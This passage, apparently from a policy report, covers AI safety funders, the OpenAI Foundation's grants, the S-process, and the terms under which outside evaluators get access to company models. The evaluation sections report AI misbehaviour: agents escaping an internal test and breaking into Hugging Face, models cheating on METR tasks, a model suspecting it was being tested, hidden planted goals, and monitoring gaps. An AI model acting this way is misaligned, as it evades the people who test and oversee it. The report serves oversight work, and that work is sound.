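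The Alignment Project is the largest of the pooled funds. The UK's AI Security Institute created it, and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the project's resources at more than £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) is about a fifth of that. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

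| Funder | Latest figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million in 2025 | Allocations to all causes, about $29 million of them for AI |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | All resources so far, over more than one round |
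| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | All money raised since late 2023 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 | One announced programme |
| Future of Life Institute | $25 million in 2021 | One announced programme |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | The size of a single grant |

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, could outspend all of these funders together. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of that year, its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

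In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with the risks of AI. It set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year. This sum covers more than the $25 billion does. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* lists life sciences, jobs and the economy, and community programmes as well as AI resilience. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to keep its earlier promise, even if all the money counted towards it.

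The foundation has made reasonable progress towards the smaller promise. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

AI resilience, a programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, gets only part of this. A few months after it started, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effect on young people, and AI model safety. Only the last is research on whether models do what people intend. The foundation wants to pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic research on alignment, but neither Taylor nor Zaremba gave a separate sum for model safety or named its recipients. An even split of the $130 million among the four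 areas would give model safety about $33 million, but the foundation has not said that the split was even.

| Step | Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Promised, with no deadline |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion in a year | All the foundation's programmes | Target |
| December 2026 | $1 billion | Grants from the previous eight months | Approved, with several hundred million dollars paid |
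| AI resilience in 2026 | More than $130 million | Four areas of risk | Being finalised when announced |
| AI model safety | No separate figure | Testing, standards and alignment research | Unknown |

Safety research competes with other causes for the foundation's money, so a reader who takes the $1 billion as a measure of spending on AI safety will greatly overestimate that spending. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and in September it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Another $50 million went to 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

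Earlier grants were much smaller. OpenAI's non-profit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI smarter than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Its grants rose to about $41 million in 2025, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 community non-profits, leaving about $500,000 for everything else. Kindora, a fundraising site that compiles tax data, also lists the Center for AI Safety among the non-profit's recent recipients.

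The approved total of $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not apply. In its defence, nearly all its wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet listed, and a new grantmaker that tried to give away $8 billion in a year would waste much of it. In August 2026 the foundation described its team as "still small" and was recruiting for more than 20 roles.

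### Leaving the choice to programme officers

Programme officers or grantmakers at Coefficient Giving look for promising work, investigate it and recommend a sum. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, which makes decisions very fast. Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety.

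Officers can also start organisations that nobody has proposed. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, staff identify something the field lacks, find someone to lead it and help that person begin. The post gives the examples of a credible scorecard of AI companies and more external auditors. This work takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for it.

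As a result, a few people have a lot of influence. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. A grantmaker who misjudges a field can misdirect it for years, and researchers whom the grantmakers have never met may struggle to get their attention.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows how such a judgement can go wrong. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the $30 million was meant to begin a partnership, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation of the grant before publication. One reader of the recruitment post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". That is harsh, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without the foundation's Holden Karnofsky on its board. But the money helped a laboratory that became one of the main competitors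 in the race the foundation feared, and the foundation's influence ended when Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

### Open calls with review

In an open call, a funder announces a subject, anyone eligible can apply, and reviewers compare the proposals. The AI Safety Fund chose its second group of grantees this way from more than 100 proposals. The Alignment Project also reviews proposals, and typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. Its subjects include economics, game theory and cryptography, so it can reach academics who have no contact with programme officers in San Francisco.

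Open calls are slower. The AI Safety Fund started in late 2023, named its first grantees in November 2024 and its second group in December 2025. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. Reviewers also tend to prefer proposals that look likely to succeed, which favours well-defined studies over unusual ideas with a small chance of changing the field. But rejected applicants can see what the rules were, and a funder who wants to support a friend needs the reviewers' approval.

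### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, in which several recommenders judge the same applicants and a program combines their numbers. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars to each applicant would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. The recommenders can revise their estimates after discussing them. The program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give small amounts to whichever applicant they think would do the most good with the next dollar, given what the applicants have already received. According to the fund, the funder also enters numbers and can use them to give some recommenders more to spend than others.

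A simplified example shows why the turns matter. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, share $400,000 and allocate $100,000 at each turn. They have scored three applicants on what the first, second and third $100,000 would achieve.

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores | Result if they take turns | Result if they average their scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
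| Training school | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 2 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, a grant she scores at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the policy group, which he scores at 9. On her second turn, Ana scores another $100,000 for the laboratory at 6 and a first $100,000 for the school at 5, so she gives the money to the laboratory. Ben then scores another $100,000 for the policy group at 7 and a first $100,000 for the school at 5, so he gives the last of the budget to the policy group.

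If Ana and Ben had averaged their scores, the four best $100,000 grants would have been the laboratory's first (6.5), the school's first (5), the policy group's first (4.5) and the laboratory's second (4). The policy group would have received half as much because Ana thinks it worthless. Taking turns therefore favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter, and an applicant whom everyone quite likes can get nothing. This bias is reasonable for a young field in which good ideas often look odd to most experts, but it also means that one recommender's mistake can get a bad project funded.

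The method has another weakness. If Ben also admired the laboratory, he could score it low, leave Ana to pay for it and spend his own share elsewhere. Discussion among the recommenders should limit this, because they would notice if someone's score did not match what that person had said about an applicant.

The real process is more complicated. In 2025 each applicant's total was the sum of recommendations from a main track, two special tracks for freedom and fairness, and a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The name suggests an imaginary recommender who uses everyone's average scores, which in the example would have given the training school some money. For 2026, the fund planned six recommenders and $10 million to $20 million for the main track, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round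 Application Announcement*. To be sure that the recommenders will consider them, applicants must also win a "speculation grant", a faster award made before the main round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders are often people from the field who do the job for a month or two. One of them commented on the recruitment post, asking how Coefficient Giving could be so short of grantmakers if temporary ones could find good uses for millions of dollars. The commenter argued that either the job was fairly easy or the fund was doing harm and should stop.

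Coefficient Giving replied that it already supported many of these groups. Some wanted money from other funders to avoid depending on it, and others were waiting for staff to review a renewal. It also said that recommenders with more time and private information might have decided some cases differently. Both sides have a point. Part-time recommenders can probably spot an established organisation that needs more money, but it is much harder for them to create a new one or to learn in a few weeks why an earlier funder had doubts.

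### When a single donor fails

The collapse of FTX's Future Fund in 2022 showed how quickly a major source of money can disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund that February. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to work on pandemics, AI and other long-term risks. By September it had committed about $160 million.

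In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not repay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. People who had left jobs or hired staff because they were promised a grant suddenly had no income to cover their costs.

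Even recipients who had been paid risked having to return the money, because FTX's creditors could try to recover funds that had belonged to customers. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to give back its $1.25 million grant. A charity that had already spent such a grant on salaries might have had to close if it was forced to repay it.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their funding. This helped many of them but also made the field more dependent on its largest remaining funder. That dependence has grown. Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures in 2026, and its staff acknowledge that money from other sources is scarcer.

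Good Ventures is a much safer donor than FTX was. It has given away money for more than a decade, and Moskovitz's fortune does not depend on customers' deposits. But Moskovitz and Tuna could lose interest, change their priorities or come under political pressure. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, largely with a single grant. If Coefficient Giving did not renew it in three years, Epoch would have to find another donor of that size or lay off much of its staff.

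### Money from AI companies and their shareholders

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who are among the best-known private funders, have all invested in Anthropic. They may well have done so because they thought a safety-minded company should succeed. But grantees know that a donor who owns shares in a developer can lose a lot of money if their research shows that the developer's models are dangerous.

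These ties are about to strengthen. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to ABC News. The founders' pledge covers their Anthropic equity, which is most of their wealth, and 80 percent of that equity would be worth about $113 billion at the offer price. If they gave that away evenly over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive more than $560 million a year, over half of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The company's 5 percent would add $5 billion for every $100 billion Anthropic is worth.

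Neither promise guarantees any money for safety research. The founders could keep theirs by funding only hospitals and malaria nets, and "public benefit" could cover almost anything. If a large share does go to AI safety, Anthropic's founders will become some of the main funders of the people who are supposed to check Anthropic.

Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. The projection was based on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, but so far only Anthropic has. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. The danger is greatest if an AI system causes a disaster, which is the case that worries safety researchers. The developers' shares would probably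 fall sharply, and so would the budgets of the organisations best placed to investigate.

The companies also pay outsiders directly, through fellowships. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to its models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. OpenAI expects fellows to produce work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic's fellows receive funding, mentoring and compute, and usually publish their research. Google mostly places students and fellows in its own research teams for several months, often to work on subjects other than safety.

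Fellowships are a good way into the field, and they give outsiders resources that few charities could provide. They are less useful as independent scrutiny, because fellows may hope for a permanent job at the company. Fellows have no direct say over releases, and OpenAI has not explained how their findings would affect its product decisions.

The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as separate from the company and independent in its charitable work, although almost the same people sit on both boards. Several of its senior staff, including Zaremba, came from OpenAI. It plans to give grantees AI tools and computing power as well as cash. The Foundation's job description for a *Program Officer, AI Resources* includes managing the relationship with OpenAI to secure model access and looking for compute from other suppliers. Other suppliers are important because a charity that runs all its experiments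 on OpenAI's models at OpenAI's expense could lose both the models and the funding if the company took offence. With cash, it could take its work elsewhere.

### Why researchers take the money anyway

Few funders besides AI companies, their shareholders and a handful of wealthy donors have been willing to pay for this research. Governments fund some of it, and the British institute is a substantial example, but a researcher who refused all money connected with AI wealth would have to turn down most grants in the field. The research would then be smaller or not happen, which would be worse for the public than research with a known conflict of interest. Developers also cause the risk the research addresses, so there is a good case that they should pay for it.

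This reply is persuasive as long as the funder cannot influence the results. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the field needs independent, exploratory work alongside the companies' own work. For the Alignment Project, OpenAI gave its money to a fund that the AI Security Institute already ran, and said the contribution would not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. A government body chooses the projects and most of the money comes from elsewhere, so an applicant who criticises OpenAI has little to fear from the company.

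The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, first managed the AI Safety Fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, took over administering the grants. The fund still uses outside proposals and review, but a university or an independent foundation would be a better manager.

### Terms that protect independence

A grant that lasts several years gives researchers time to publish something unwelcome before they have to ask for more money. Redwood's new funding covers two years and Epoch's covers three, which is much better than annual renewal. The protection runs out towards the end of the grant, when the recipient has to apply again, so a funder should decide on renewal at least a year before the money stops. Savings like MIRI's give similar protection.

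Having several funders helps in a similar way. A charity that gets 80 percent of its budget from one donor cannot survive that donor's departure without drastic cuts, while one with four equal donors loses only a quarter of its budget if one leaves. The donors should also have different sources of wealth, because four people who all hold Anthropic stock would lose money on the same day if its price fell. Donors who hold such shares can reduce this risk by selling some early and putting the proceeds into ordinary investments.

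In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, under which its funder promises to match other people's donations to an organisation at a set rate. This gives recipients a reason to look for new donors and those donors a reason to contribute. Coefficient Giving makes much larger grants, so it could do a great deal of good by offering something similar.

Control over publication matters most. A funder can reasonably ask to see a paper before it appears, in case it reveals a security flaw or a trade secret. The grant agreement should set a deadline for this review, because a company could otherwise suppress a finding by delaying its review. The agreement should also limit what the funder can ask the researchers to remove, leave the final decision to the researchers, and let them publish results that make the funder look bad.

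## Giving outside evaluators access to company models

A grant can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but they still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer attaches conditions to this access, which affect the test results as well as the evaluator's independence. A model may pass an outside test because it is safe, or because the test was too short or too shallow to find the fault.

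### How the terms change the result

Evaluators first negotiate how much access they get to the model. Most can only send it questions and read the answers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team that could only ask questions failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it is plausible that a hidden goal is hard to detect from a model's answers alone.

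Evaluators also benefit from seeing the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52 percent of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the good score.

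A low cap on usage can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model's danger. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and results were still improving at the 100 million limit.

Too little time can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When people checked the successes and removed those in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses all three cases to argue that a score means little unless the evaluator explains how the test was run.

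OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval to publish anything about an unreleased model, including answers they obtained from it. One excerpt makes even the terms of the agreement confidential, which could stop evaluators from telling readers what they had agreed to leave out. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and never ties payment to the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, though evaluators may still hope to be invited back.

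### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that would make it more precise.

Suppose a model scores badly on a hacking test, and an evaluator wants to know whether it lacks the skill or is hiding it. At the first level, AL1, the evaluator can question a version of the model trained without refusals and read its reasoning. If the model never mentions holding back, the evaluator cannot tell much more. At AL2, the evaluator can also train the model further on examples of successful hacking. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the skill. At AL3, the evaluator can also look inside the model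 for signs of deception while it answers, and compare the result with the developer's full internal test records.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it with safety filters on or off, and read its reasoning | Outline of the training data, list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
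| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own examples and see how likely it thought each possible word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also examine and change its internal workings | Also detailed training data, full test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the result |

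Charnock and colleagues think the EU code requires at least AL1 and that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They admit that their reading of the code is open to dispute. They based the levels on public information, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had been able to examine the internal workings of a closed model in this way. AVERI, a body Miles Brundage launched that month, has a different framework with four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

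A developer cannot make up for shallow access to a model by giving evaluators more information or time. Evaluators who can only query the model will struggle to find a hidden trigger, even with a full description of the training data. Evaluators with deep access also need enough time to use it, and three days is too short.

### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about outside testing of their best public model. OpenAI answered for GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests before release.

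| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model? | British and American government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | AI Security Institute, on hacking | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others |
| Deepest access | Version trained without refusals, with reasoning on request | Relevant safety filters switched off | Blank | Version trained without refusals |
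| Limits on use | Above the public limit, but capped | Above the public limit where needed, but capped | Blank | Above the public limit, but capped |
| Money | Free use of its models for the tests | Pays evaluators, whatever they conclude | Blank | Blank |
| Publication | Several arrangements, most with OpenAI's review | Its own summaries | Evaluators publish after review, and Anthropic writes its own summary | Blank |

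OpenAI gave one evaluator access for more than two weeks, and no company reported a longer period. The next option on the form was more than three weeks, so the evaluator had at most about 15 business days, short of the 20 that the EU code considers appropriate for most tests. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had even less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about a week.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what goes into their own model reports. OpenAI shows evaluators its summaries so they can correct factual errors, and it lets some of them publish separately. Google DeepMind described only its own high-level summaries, so readers of those have to trust the company to include the worst finding.

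OpenAI was fairly open about its financial ties to evaluators. It listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It left Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular off that list, though it said they had no governance ties to it. METR can afford to be stricter about financial ties than most evaluators because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update.

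Anthropic left blank the questions about its evaluators' independence, the depth and length of their access, the limits on use, and whether it keeps records of their tests. It referred the institute to its published safety reports, which may answer some of them. But it had little reason to skip questions that two close competitors answered, and the missing answers make it impossible to compare the three companies properly.

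The most worrying answer came from OpenAI, which said that outside testers finished their work after staff across the company had begun using the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a check that finishes just before public release can come too late.

### METR's three weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed much deeper access for a review of the system that monitors its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A METR researcher had already spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic,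 which METR announced in March.

The review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the researchers finished. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary. In some earlier evaluations METR was free to disclose what a company had removed, but here it could not disclose this independently. METR and Redwood accepted these terms for a pilot and said they expected more openness in future. Keeping the details of a security flaw private is sensible, but the public summary gives readers little basis for judging how serious the gaps were.

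OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the organisations had not checked the fixes. By late October, OpenAI's monitoring covered all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the system caught a model that had reached the internet during training. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

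The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew what had happened at Hugging Face when it built the new system. It isn't clear how much the review contributed, since OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring while the researchers were there.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

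Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. By that standard, Accenture should not have the job, however good Faculty's researchers are.

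By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That is probably true of an audit of the whole company, but six people can investigate one question well. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October.

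OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Arrangement | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
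| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run, with a second project still under discussion | Not specified in the announcement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

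In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but thought Goodfire's looked like contract work. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR's project is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

These terms give the evaluators much less access than employees have. They cannot read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships,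 according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams in many cases, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute linked to its dealings with METR. The three called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. They are right, although the projects are still worth having. Apollo's could be the most informative, but it lasts four months and will not end before March 2027.

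Apollo also negotiated the best publication terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove information for being confidential, but not merely for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which lets readers decide how much to trust them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

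### Security and independence

Developers have good reasons to be careful. They worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, and the same few organisations test several companies' models. Evaluators could pass on secrets without stealing anything, because people remember useful ideas. Some of the data available at AL2 can reveal a model's size and design, and someone could misuse a model trained without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

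These dangers justify strict rules on how evaluators handle information, but they are a weaker reason to limit what evaluators can investigate. The July review dealt with much of the risk by having the researchers work only on company devices, and Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts and logs of every file an evaluator opens. Technology can also protect the evaluators' secrets. Google DeepMind has taken part in tests that hide an evaluator's questions from the company, so that the company cannot train its model on them.

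Security is a weak reason for limiting evaluators to an approved list of employees. An evaluator who can already read source code won't learn many more trade secrets from an engineer who isn't on the list, but may well hear about a problem that managers would prefer not to discuss. OpenAI has a better case for withholding Slack as a whole, since it must contain a lot of private and commercial material, but it could still open the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents.

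Giving evaluators twenty business days is difficult for companies because a model can change so much in a month that the tested version is no longer the one released. Embedding evaluators eases this problem because they can start during training. It also gives them time to read the evidence themselves. METR and Redwood had only six days on site for their investigation of the Hugging Face incident and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

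Some evaluators believe outside testing will soon be of little use without deeper access. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. The 52 percent figure for GPT-5.5 supports this warning, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test ends.

### Minimum terms for a credible finding

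Evaluators should be free to choose their own methods and to follow up surprises within an agreed subject. For a model much more capable than the last one, they need at least AL2 access and 20 business days. They should finish before most of the company's staff start using the model, and the company should tell them about any later changes to it. Usage limits should be high enough for the evaluators to see whether results are still improving. If results are still improving, the report should describe the score as a minimum.

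The evaluation report should identify the version tested, the tools and budget the model had, and the checks for cheating and deliberate underperformance. It should also disclose who paid and any other business between the evaluator and the company. A fee is acceptable if it makes up only a small part of the evaluator's income.

As with a grant, the developer's review of the text should have a deadline and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. The evaluator must also be free to say that something is missing and whether it matters. Evaluators should be able to speak to any willing employee without telling the employee's manager.

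The best evidence that such terms work is a published finding unwelcome to the developer. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI carrying out AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn.

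## Protecting researchers who disagree or go public

A company's own researchers usually see a fault in a model well before outside evaluators do, but they have more to lose by talking about it. If they keep quiet, the directors who could delay the model may never hear of the problem. Directors and regulators may also take a safety team's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a silent team can be worse than having none.

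Several things discourage researchers from speaking out. They sign confidentiality agreements that cover most of what they learn at work. Part of their pay comes as shares that vest, or become theirs, only if they stay for a set time. Management decides which papers they can publish. They can also lose their jobs, in a field with few other employers. These pressures work even if nobody threatens them. A researcher who is six weeks away from receiving a large block of shares may well decide to put off raising a concern.

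### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Under the company's documents, people who refused could lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales where staff could sell their equity for cash. Some people had only seven days to decide whether to sign.

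Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company. He later put its value at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, the same week Jan Leike left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers, which Altman had signed in April 2023. He may have signed them without reading them closely, in which case he missed a term that affected everyone who left.

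Within days OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. That August, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024). Under the old terms, a former employee who had signed would have risked losing their vested equity by writing that.

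The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, so the company's defence that it never used the power is only partly reassuring. Outsiders cannot count the people the threat silenced, because those people could not mention the agreement. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and freed the people who had signed them to speak. That October it promised not to use such clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

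Confidentiality duties still applied. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect people who went public after that had failed. A month later, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to disclose such information.

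### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and was not on a safety team. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is a good answer to people who call talk of extinction a marketing trick.

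Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. At a Stanford event in November, he agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. That makes him look less principled but does little to discredit his warning, because his shares would probably lose value if governments believed him and restrained OpenAI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a fault, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it might, because companies in a race end up cutting corners or skipping oversight steps. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China,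 which helped to justify pressing ahead.

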